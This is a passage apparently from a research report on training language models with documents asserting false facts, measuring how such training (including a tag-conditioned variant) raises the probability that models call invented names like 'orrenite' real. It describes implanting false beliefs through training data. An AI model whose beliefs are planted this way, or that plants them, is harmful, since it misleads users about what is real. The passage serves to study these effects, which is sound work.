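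The training also changed how models judged names unrelated to it. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". For names they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite, the average probability was 0.8% in the original model, 34% in models trained on a single unrelated false fact, and 12% in the model trained to accept facts in the tag. After training on a single fact, famous fictional names such as Hogwarts rose only from 0.2% to 6%, and real names stayed at about 95%. Training is therefore more likely to blur the distinction between obscure real things and invented ones than to make models mistake well-known fiction for fact. Invented biographies in the training data of later models could in principle have the same effect, but each single-fact model was trained on 10,000 documents that all supported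 the same false claim.
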